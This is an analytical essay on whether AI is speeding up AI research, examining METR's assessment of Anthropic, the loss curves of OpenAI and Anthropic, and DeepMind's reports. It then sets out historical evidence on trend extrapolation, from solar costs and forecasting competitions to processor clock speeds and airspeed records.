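This estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could support a different account, in which scores jumped once with Anthropic's larger Mythos models and otherwise kept rising at their old pace. The unreleased models make that account hard to defend. They also raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9 times, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well, which would mean that the pace increased,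 but by less than METR's main estimate.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now moving twice as fast, AI by itself would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier rate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Hiring is harder to rule out. Of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment, dprkay counts one who named hiring as the biggest factor and another who put it among the top two. A third preferred a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

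Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details might help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80% figure. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Although the figure is not a measurement, it has some value as the judgement of an outside team with unusual access.

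Anthropic's estimates were in the same range. In a report published in August, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

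Individual researchers feel a much larger effect. In informal polls that Brinsa describes, staff at Anthropic estimated that the company's best internal model had sped up their individual work about twelvefold on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but even at face value it is compatible with a company that is only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes a share s of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

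1 / (1 − s + s/12)

which equals two when s is 6/11, or about 55%. If AI did that 55% instantly, the process would still be only 2.2 times as fast as before, because the other 45% would take as long as ever. Much faster progress requires AI to take over more kinds of work, such as choosing which experiments to run, or to reduce the time researchers spend waiting for training runs. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

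Davidson regards the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, which he says "could still go either way". The assessment made him much more confident that better models lead to more research labour, since about two years' worth of progress on the index had produced more useful labour than he expected. It also counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too, but it doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones.

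### One speed-up at each company

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024, which breaks the ECI trend down by company. The acceleration of 2024 was mainly OpenAI's, and OpenAI led the industry for a while afterwards. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents weren't good enough in 2024. nostalgebraist therefore questions whether agents caused Anthropic's speed-up, which could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning arriving a year later.

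This would help explain why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. But if other companies had already sped up, adding their models would also make progress before October 2025 look faster and lower the ratio.

OpenAI offers a rough test, because its researchers also have AI assistance. If that assistance were the main cause, OpenAI's progress should have sped up a second time. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives AECI scores for several OpenAI models. They rose from 127 for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 149 for o3 in April 2025, or about 24 points a year. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November 2026, a rise of about 17 points a year since o3. These figures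 show no sign of a second speed-up, although an average over 19 months could hide a recent one, and the earlier period includes the initial jump from reasoning.

The timing of Anthropic's progress is a weak point in the argument. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, already had reasoning training and scored 7.6 points above the model released four months earlier. If Anthropic had already gotten much of its gain from reasoning by then, something else must have increased its pace in late 2025. nostalgebraist can answer that the larger gain came only when Anthropic scaled up reasoning training, but outsiders don't know when that happened.

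The two explanations also overlap. METR thinks non-AI factors played a large part in late 2025, and attributes the pace mostly to AI only in October 2026. dprkay suspects the speed-up was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached two only recently. The feedback loop predicts a series of steeper and steeper straight lines on the AECI, which would mean superexponential growth in the time horizon, whereas one jump from reinforcement learning would leave a single steeper line. The scores are still too noisy, and cover too short a period, to show which pattern is occurring.

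### The loss curves

The sharpest acceleration is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to it and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The later decline is about seven times as fast, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range as four to ten times, depending on the fit.

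If compute grows at a steady exponential rate, scaling laws imply that loss falls by a little less each year. The fall would speed up only with a burst of extra compute, better methods, or both. If AI has started to improve pretraining research, it would produce this kind of speed-up.

But the loss curve has been a poor guide to what OpenAI's models can do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although capability scores rose steeply. 机器之心's figures for individual models illustrate this.

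| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while loss barely changed, because the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure those gains.

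Loss also began to fall faster in early 2026 without a matching break in the ECI or in METR's own capability index. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, such as written reasoning, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat. OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and on this skill in different proportions over time. METR describes the explanation as a possibility, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports. If it is right, OpenAI's better pretraining may have kept capability scores rising as other gains slowed, so loss could fall seven times as fast while the overall pace of progress stayed about the same.

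The flat years before 2026 also suggest a simpler cause of the speedup than AI-assisted research. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later by gw's estimate, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. OpenAI would have had time to apply the accumulated research and then do a larger training run on compute it already had. gw doesn't claim this is definitely what happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

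OpenAI's research could have advanced steadily throughout the period, with its results reaching the models only in 2026. The chart would then show a flat line followed by a steep one. Loss fell by 0.143 between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so the steady pace would have been about 0.057 a year. On gw's account, the line should become less steep once OpenAI has used up the backlog of delayed work. The line had not clearly done so by November, when an unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732. If the steep fall continues well into 2027, the backlog will become a less convincing explanation.

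The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into fragments for the model to predict, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 90 and the old tokenizer splits it into 100 fragments, for an average loss of 0.90. If a new one splits it into 90 longer fragments, the average is 1.00, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Without a correction, the change could have hidden some progress between those two models and made the early line too flat, but it couldn't have caused the steep fall two years later, in 2026.

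Anthropic's curve is a partial check, because it comes from different models and test data. Loss on Anthropic's data fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 (0.313 in March 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.279 in February 2025). It then fell by about 0.025 a year to Mythos Preview (0.250 in April 2026), and by about 0.043 a year from there to an unreleased model (0.225 in November). Fable 5.2, which came after Mythos Preview, is the best released model, at 0.237.

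Including unreleased models can exaggerate a change like this. They are dated by when the company had them, months before the public would have, so plotting them with models dated by release makes the end of the line steeper. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks the difference is partly because OpenAI's loss was unusually flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, which fits gw's account of a backlog at OpenAI. The apparent speed-up at Anthropic also makes it less likely that the recent improvement is purely an artefact of OpenAI's test set.

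Larger training runs don't seem to explain Anthropic's progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer, and Kaplan attributes most of the growth in ability over the past few years to better methods. The feedback loop should produce better methods, but human researchers produce them too, and the loss curves don't show whether people or AI found them.

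### Google DeepMind's steady progress

If AI assistance were enough to double the pace of research, we would expect other companies with similar models to speed up too. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

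A month later, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported the interview on 29 November.

Both statements may be true. AI could have contributed a lot of research while the remaining problems became harder at the same rate, which would keep progress steady, as in the middle row of the table. DeepMind may also have sped up after collecting the data for its October report. But Kavukcuoglu gave no figures showing an acceleration, so the measured index deserves more weight for now.

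Anthropic could be ahead of DeepMind in using AI for research, or it could be getting a delayed gain from reinforcement learning. More data would normally help separate these explanations, because a delayed gain should level off into a steady pace and a strong feedback loop should spread to other companies. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Slower progress at Anthropic in early 2027 could therefore be due to that delay rather than a weak feedback loop.

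## How well technology trends have predicted the future

AI's record is too short to show how often a steady trend continues. Other technologies have longer records, so researchers can test how well extending their past trends would have predicted what came next. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviews 25 studies of trend extrapolation and notes that no method is generally accepted as the best. It adds that success depends on picking a suitable curve, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance which curve that is.

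In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured how wrong forecasts from a simple curve would have been. They collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polystyrene, and kept the 53 that had become significantly cheaper. For each one they made hindcasts, taking six years of data at a time and extending the average yearly change into the years that followed. Using every possible starting year gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 looked 20 years ahead or less.

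The trends were steady enough to be useful. Several broke, but the breaks were "not so large and so common" that they made forecasting hopeless. Farmer and Lafond found no tendency for forecasts up to 11 years ahead to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Beyond that, progress was usually a little slower than forecast, although few of the records are long enough to test such distant forecasts. Longer records also gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes, but fewer than a third of the technologies have enough data to test longer records. If rates of progress had been shifting all the time, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

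### Fixed lines and random walks

A forecaster who fits a straight line to data usually assumes that the line is fixed and that each point deviates from it independently. So if a materials shortage makes a product 20% more expensive than the line predicts this year, the forecaster still expects next year's price to fall on the line.

Farmer and Lafond instead treated progress as a random walk with drift. Each year's log cost is last year's, plus an average change μ (the drift), plus a random shock n:

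y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

In this model, the 20% is permanent unless a later shock cancels it, so the new forecast starts from the higher price. As shocks accumulate, the cost can end up far from any line drawn through the early data. The random walk's forecasts were more accurate on average than those from a fixed line, especially over short periods.

Under this model, only the first and last data points help to estimate the slope, even if many points between them lie neatly on a line. The estimate is the average yearly change in log cost, which equals the last log cost minus the first, divided by the number of years, because the values in between cancel.

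The size of the forecast error has two sources. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, and suppose the forecaster has m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. The τ future shocks add up to a variance of τK². The estimated slope is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m, and using it for τ years multiplies that by τ². The total is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

AI forecasters who start from 2019 have about seven yearly changes to work with. The table gives the standard error for a record of that length and, for comparison, the error that the usual regression formula implies for a fixed line with equally noisy year-to-year changes.

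| Years ahead | Error if the line is fixed | Error if shocks accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0K | 1.6K |
| 5 | 1.2K | 2.9K |
| 10 | 1.7K | 4.9K |

At ten years, the random walk's error is three times as large as the fixed line's, yet a forecaster with seven years of data could easily mistake one pattern for the other. Farmer and Lafond say that most of their series are far too short for standard statistical tests to distinguish the two. METR uses the fixed-line approach, regressing time horizons on release date. If shocks to AI progress accumulate, a range calculated that way will be too narrow, and increasingly so for more distant dates.

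Solar module prices illustrate these multiples in dollars. Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, so the price falls by about 10% in an average year, and the change in a typical year differs from that by around 15 percentage points. Suppose a module costs $1 today and a forecaster has data on seven yearly price changes.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
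| 2 | $0.82 | $0.51 to $1.31 |
| 5 | $0.61 | $0.26 to $1.43 |
| 10 | $0.37 | $0.09 to $1.57 |

The fall in solar module prices is one of the best-known trends in technology, but seven years of data aren't enough to rule out that modules will be more expensive in a decade.

The true range is wider still. The simple formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as those Farmer and Lafond observed, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones. With the correction that best fitted their forecasts, the ten-year range becomes $0.05 to $2.48. Using all 33 yearly changes in their solar data narrows the corrected range to $0.09 to $1.53. From this full record, they estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

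### Coal, nuclear power and solar modules

Farmer and Lafond begin their paper by comparing the costs of coal, nuclear and solar power. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no overall trend, and is now roughly what it was in 1890. The cost of nuclear electricity has risen by a factor of two or three since the first commercial plant opened in 1956. Solar cells were first put to practical use in 1958, on the Vanguard I satellite. In 2013 dollars, the cost of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to 82 cents in 2013.

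Someone in 1960 who knew that "energy technology improves" would have known almost nothing useful about these three. Even experts who knew much more underestimated American nuclear costs by about a factor of three for several decades. Trends differ between technologies, so a forecaster has to measure each technology's trend separately.

Sometimes a trend holds for only part of a technology. Coal power looked for a while like an improving technology because plants became cheaper to build until about 1980, but fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of the electricity, and its price has no downward trend. A typical plant turns about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. Doubling that share would be a major feat of engineering, but it would only halve the fuel cost per unit of electricity, while solar modules halve in price about every seven and a half years.

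Related technologies often improve at similar speeds. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the costs of transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes fell by between 30% and 44% a year, while those of most chemicals fell by between 1% and 11%. This gives a little support to joelbkr's working assumption that AI abilities in different fields improve at similar rates. But the costs of solar and nuclear power, which are also loosely related, moved in opposite directions.

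### Time trends and experience curves

All these forecasts put the date on the horizontal axis, and many economists would object that time doesn't make anything cheaper. They prefer an experience curve, which plots cost against cumulative production, meaning all the units anyone has ever made. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) sets out the usual reasoning: cumulative production measures experience, experience leads to improvements, and improvements cut costs. Theodore Wright proposed the idea in 1936 after studying aircraft. In Wright's law, the standard version, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage:

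log cost = constant + ω·log(cumulative production)

Early studies suggested a cut of about 20% per doubling. For solar modules, ω is −0.38, which makes the cut 23%.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) ran the same kind of hindcast on 51 technologies, using both methods. The results were nearly identical, and when one method predicted too low a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Experience curves did slightly better, but Lafond and colleagues gave them the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would also have had to predict.

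Predicting cost from cumulative production and predicting it from time give similar results because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles at regular intervals, a fixed percentage cut in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage cut per year. In the solar data, the log of cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year. Multiplying this by −0.38, the change in log cost per unit increase in log production, gives a yearly change in log cost of −0.121, the same as the time trend fitted directly.

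To tell the methods apart, a researcher needs periods when production growth sped up or slowed down sharply. Cumulative production smooths these out, because one unusual year hardly changes a total built up over decades. Lafond and colleagues derive a formula for this effect. If production grows by about 10% a year, the growth of cumulative production fluctuates less than a quarter as much as the growth of production itself.

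An experience curve can easily fit progress that has little to do with experience, as it does for milk. Cumulative American milk production grew by only 0.7% a year, while the measure of cost fell by 2% a year. The fitted curve therefore implies that each doubling of production cuts cost by 83%, although a doubling would take about a century. Part of that figure comes from how Lafond and colleagues estimated production before their records began. Still, it seems unlikely that dairy farming improved mainly because farmers had produced slightly more milk.

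Research creates the same problem. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) points out that if companies spend more on research while they expand production, a curve that plots cost against production alone attributes the effects of both to production. Falling costs can also increase production, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues say that nobody has established that production causes the fall in cost.

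Wright's law and the time trend give similar forecasts while production keeps growing at the same rate, but they can differ a lot if growth changes. If factories stopped expanding, cumulative production would take longer and longer to double, so Wright's law would predict a smaller percentage drop in cost each year, while the time trend would predict the same percentage drop as before.

AI forecasters face the same difficulty with scaling laws and time trends, because for years compute grew about as smoothly as cumulative production does.

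### Forecasting competitions and damped trends

Straight-line extrapolation has done less well in a different set of tests. Since the early 1980s, the forecaster Spyros Makridakis has organised competitions that test how well forecasting methods predict the withheld end of many real data series, mostly from business and economics, such as company sales. In the first competition, methods that continued a linear trend typically overshot in their long-range forecasts.

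Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, proposed letting the trend fade. Their method first estimates the current level and the current growth per step. The straight-line forecast adds the full growth at every step. The damped forecast multiplies it by a number φ, between 0 and 1, once more at each step:

forecast for h steps ahead = level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)·growth

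With a damping factor of φ = 0.9, the forecast adds 1.7 years' worth of growth at today's pace over the first two years and 5.9 over the first ten. The total never exceeds nine years' worth, however long the forecast runs. Forecasters estimate φ from the data, so a series with a persistent trend gets a φ close to 1, which means little damping.

Gardner and McKenzie tested damping on the competition's 1,001 series. The mean error was 16.2% when the trend could be damped and 18.1% when it was straight. The difference was very small one step ahead (8.3% against 8.7%) but larger for monthly series 18 months ahead (21.7% against 24.8%). These gains were modest, but later evidence also favoured damping. In *Why the damped trend works* (2009), they fitted the method to 3,003 series from a later competition, and the best fit included damping in 84% or 70% of cases, depending on how they set the starting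 values.

The fourth competition, M4, had 100,000 series and was partly an attempt to replicate the earlier results (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018, *The M4 Competition*). Castle, Doornik and Hendry, who entered it, put damping trends first in their list of lessons in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (2019). After the competition, they tried a very crude form of damping that halves the estimated average past growth. On the 23,000 yearly series, forecast up to six years ahead, its average percentage error was 13.55, compared with 13.91 for the much more elaborate method they had submitted.

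This evidence is not enough to conclude that forecasters should halve the AI trend. In a smaller sample of 111 series, Gardner and McKenzie found that most of the yearly ones had strong trends. The method damped only about a fifth of those, and was about as accurate as it was without damping. A rival system that damped every series produced forecasts well below the data whenever the trend was strong. Company sales mostly have weak, erratic trends, while Farmer and Lafond deliberately chose technologies that were clearly improving. This difference probably explains most of the disagreement between the two kinds of test.

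Damping would have made a forecast from the METR data much worse. Extending the seven-month doubling time from GPT-4 already gave a time horizon far short of the working week that the best models reached by November 2026. Halving the growth rate would have given just 35 minutes. One case doesn't overturn an average over thousands of series, but it shows how far off a forecast can be when that average is applied to a technology that is speeding up.

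On the other hand, AI forecasts assume more aggressive growth than most of the forecasts that failed in the early competitions. Gardner and McKenzie compared damping with a linear trend. The AI trend is exponential, and they called exponential trends "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting.

### How far the results apply to AI

Technologies that improve at different speeds are easier to compare when errors are measured in years of normal progress. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more erratic. For the fast ones, K, the size of one standard shock, is roughly 0.76 times the yearly change in log cost, or about three quarters of a year's progress. With a seven-year record, the simple formula then gives a two-year forecast a 95% range from slightly negative progress to about 4.4 years' worth.

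AI has stayed within that range, but barely. At the pace METR measured for 2024 and 2025, AI made about four years of progress in two, judged by the old seven-month doubling time. That acceleration may look like a new era on a chart of AI progress, but it would not be extraordinary compared with other fast-improving technologies. Some of those technologies, though, improve much more steadily than average. A standard shock to transistor costs equaled about half a year's progress, and if AI progress is really that steady, the acceleration is harder to dismiss as chance.

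The 53 technologies are an odd group to draw conclusions about AI from. By Farmer and Lafond's classification, 39 of them are chemicals or metals. Much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so those series end just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of many chemicals' raw materials. Long series also supply far more forecasts than short ones. The 79-year record for milk accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, or about a fifth. Farmer and Lafond found that the main results changed little when they gave every technology equal weight or discarded a random half of them.

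Those checks can't correct for technologies that never entered the data. Researchers compile long cost records mainly for products that succeeded, and Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong bias in their own sample for a similar reason. Farmer and Lafond also used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, and dropped 13 that failed this test, including nuclear power and crude oil. If a product had become cheaper for ten years and then returned to its original price, it would probably have been dropped too, and the results would leave out the forecasts that went wrong in its eleventh year. Forecasters at the time couldn't have known which technologies to leave out, so real forecasts would have done somewhat worse than these hindcasts.

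Cost is also a different kind of quantity from those on AI charts. The price of a kilowatt-hour is easy to track because a kilowatt-hour is the same today as it was in 1960. Farmer and Lafond had trouble with products such as televisions, which improved so much that the price of "a television" stopped meaning the same thing. Measures of AI ability consistently have this problem. The falling price of a fixed benchmark score would match Farmer and Lafond's data more closely than the time horizon does.

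Training compute is more like a technology's production than its cost, and Farmer and Lafond thought production was more likely to depart systematically from an exponential trend. Their one extrapolation of production, given without error bars, had solar power supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027, which is far more than it will. Official scenarios made the opposite error by showing solar growth levelling off too soon, so actual growth fell between the exponential trend and the official projections.

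A forecaster can extrapolate from only seven years of AI data, provided the error bars are wide enough. Farmer and Lafond made their forecasts from six years of data, and their error bars, once corrected, remained accurate for two decades.

However, their formula can't support the claim that a trend will last forever, because it assumes that the drift never changes. For a typical fast technology with a seven-year record, the formula's 95% range for 100 years ahead (τ = 100) is 42 to 158 years' worth of progress. This would make a permanent stall in the next few decades almost impossible. That confidence comes from the assumption of constant drift, since the main tests stopped at 20 years and most of the technologies had less than 20 years of data.

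## Smooth trends that ended abruptly

Farmer and Lafond's formula leaves out sudden, lasting changes in the rate of progress. Such changes occurred in processor clock speeds, airspeed records, world population and the cost of DNA sequencing. Growth slowed or stopped in all of them except sequencing, where costs began to fall much faster. People remember these trends because they broke, so the examples can show how trends end but can't be used to estimate how often they do. Hindcasts across dozens of technologies are a much better way to estimate that frequency.

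### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it performs per second. Gruener, in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, follows Intel's chips from the 8088 of 1979, which ran at 5 megahertz (million steps per second), to the 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4 of 2004. That is a 760-fold increase in 25 years, or a doubling every 2.6 years. Growth was faster between mid-1996 and late 2002, when the speed of Intel's fastest desktop chip rose from 200 megahertz to 3.06 gigahertz, doubling about every 20 months.

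Intel expected much faster chips. It promised 10 gigahertz by 2005 in a slide reproduced by the hardware site AnandTech (*Facts from Intel*). According to Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors*, the company expected to sell chips of 10 to 20 gigahertz by the end of the decade. In March 2002, its chief technology officer, Pat Gelsinger, predicted that the typical desktop computer would run at 30 gigahertz in 2010 (Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002)). Extending the 25-year trend gives about 5 gigahertz in 2005 and 19 in 2010, so the forecast of 10 to 20 gigahertz was in line with the trend and the other two were well above it. At the faster pace of 1996 to 2002, though, Intel would have reached 10 gigahertz in late 2005. Two decades after the Pentium 4, the fastest desktop chips reached about 6 gigahertz, in short bursts.

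The trend had depended on a property of transistors, the tiny electrical switches that make up a processor. In 1974, Robert Dennard of IBM worked out how engineers could shrink them and make chips faster without making them hotter. The power that a switching transistor uses is proportional to

C·V²·f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise its voltage by one volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink every length to 0.7 of what it was and lower the voltage in the same proportion. C falls to 0.7, V² falls to 0.49, and the smaller transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses half as much power, and twice as many fit into the same area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. This is Dennard scaling. It works only if the voltage keeps falling.

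| Change per generation | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 2 times | 2 times |
| Switching speed | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Energy per switch | 0.34 times | 0.7 times |
| Power per square millimetre | Unchanged | 2 times |

Voltages stopped falling because transistors leak current. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, and engineers who lower the supply voltage have to lower the threshold too, or the chip slows down. But a little current flows even below the threshold, and it grows exponentially as the threshold drops. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, gives figures that imply leakage grows tenfold for every 80 millivolts the threshold drops. One generation of ideal scaling would lower a threshold of 0.3 volts to 0.21, multiplying leakage by about 13. The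 chip's temperature determines this rate, so making transistors smaller doesn't improve it.

Starting with the 130-nanometre generation, which reached the market around 2001, supply voltages fell slowly or not at all. Shape of Code's *dennard scaling a necessary condition for moores law* (2026) puts the practical minimum at about one volt. It also describes another leak, through the insulating layer under the gate, which became serious once that layer was less than seven atoms thick.

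Clock speeds had been rising smoothly, but faster than Dennard scaling could explain. Horowitz and colleagues found that they doubled with each generation, although the transistors themselves became only about 1.4 times as fast. Designers got the rest mainly by dividing the work into shorter steps, which could not go on for long and used a lot of power. Even while voltages were roughly following Dennard's rule, power per unit of area rose 30-fold.

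Engineers had known about the leakage for decades. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* traces the warnings to Dennard's own 1974 paper, which noted that the current below the threshold "does not scale as desired". In 1995, Dennard and two co-authors published guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004 and expected leakage to remain relatively harmless until then, which was very nearly the right date. The industry's 1999 roadmap warned of a "Red Brick Wall" by 2005, meaning a set of requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, and the 2001 edition said it might come as early as 2003.

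It was much harder to tell whether someone would find a solution. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, expected Moore's law to last another decade but warned that power would limit what designers could do with it. In the same speech, he said that no one "wants to carry a nuclear reactor in their laptop onto a plane" (The Register, 2001). A year later he made his 30-gigahertz prediction. He evidently understood the problem and expected engineers to solve it, as they had solved earlier ones.

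Intel gave up on raising clock speeds in 2004. In May it cancelled its next Pentium 4, Tejas, and a related server chip, and brought forward dual-core chips, which put two processors on one piece of silicon (Burt (2004), *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*). A spokesman told IT World Canada that Intel made the change because dual-core chips made more business sense, not because of engineering difficulties. But reports at the time described the cancelled chips as even more power-hungry than the model already on sale, and high power use is also a good business reason to drop a chip. Bernard Meyerson, IBM's chief technologist for systems, was blunter, saying "Classical scaling is dead" (*Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*, Kurzweil Library, 2004). In October Intel also dropped a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 that it had already postponed (*Intel decides speed matters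 less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium*, The Register, 2004).

Transistor counts kept rising. In 2007, chipmakers replaced the leaky gate insulator with a hafnium-based material that gave the same electrical effect in a thicker layer. Intel's last major Pentium 4 design, from 2004, had 125 million transistors, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. That is a doubling every 1.9 years, although part of the increase comes from the H100 being about seven times larger. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant, Kodali et al., 2021) uses clock frequency as its example of a measure whose trend ended too soon while other measures of the same technology continued.

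Designers used the extra transistors to do more things at once. If a core running at half speed can manage with 30% less voltage, each operation takes about half the energy, because energy depends on V². Two slow cores can then do the work of one fast core for half the power. As Horowitz and colleagues point out, this helps only if the program has enough work that can be divided between cores. Training a neural network does, since it consists largely of multiplications that thousands of processors can do at the same time. The end of the clock-speed trend therefore did little to slow the growth of AI training compute, but programs that must run one step at a time have never regained their old rate of improvement.

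### Airspeed records

The official airspeed record rose for 70 years, from 41 kilometres an hour in 1906 to 3,530 in 1976. After rapid early gains, it doubled about every 13 years between 1913 and 1965.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Record (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Piston engine and propeller | 204 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston engine and propeller | 755 |
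| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet with afterburner | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet with afterburner and air bypass | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71A | Turbojet with afterburner and air bypass | 3,530 |

New kinds of engines kept top speeds rising. A propeller loses efficiency as its tips approach the speed of sound, and the fastest piston-engined aircraft today is only about 13% faster than the Messerschmitt of 1939. A turbojet has no propeller, and an afterburner adds thrust by burning more fuel in the exhaust. At top speed, the engines of the SR-71, an American spy plane, sent much of the incoming air around their cores and straight into the afterburners. At that speed they worked much like ramjets, which Alexander calls the last technology in the series.

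The airspeed record had nearly stopped rising by the time it was last broken in 1976. It rose by only 6% between 1965 and 1976, and closely related aircraft with the same type of engine set both records. Each further increase was harder because air resistance heats an aircraft roughly in proportion to the square of its speed. Lockheed had to build the SR-71 mostly from titanium because aluminium would have weakened in the heat.

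But faster flight was still possible. The rocket-powered X-15 had already flown twice as fast, although it could not hold the official record because a bomber launched it in midair. In 2004 NASA flew a small unpiloted aircraft, the X-43A, at more than nine times the speed of sound. Its engine ran for only about ten seconds, but it took oxygen from the air like a jet engine.

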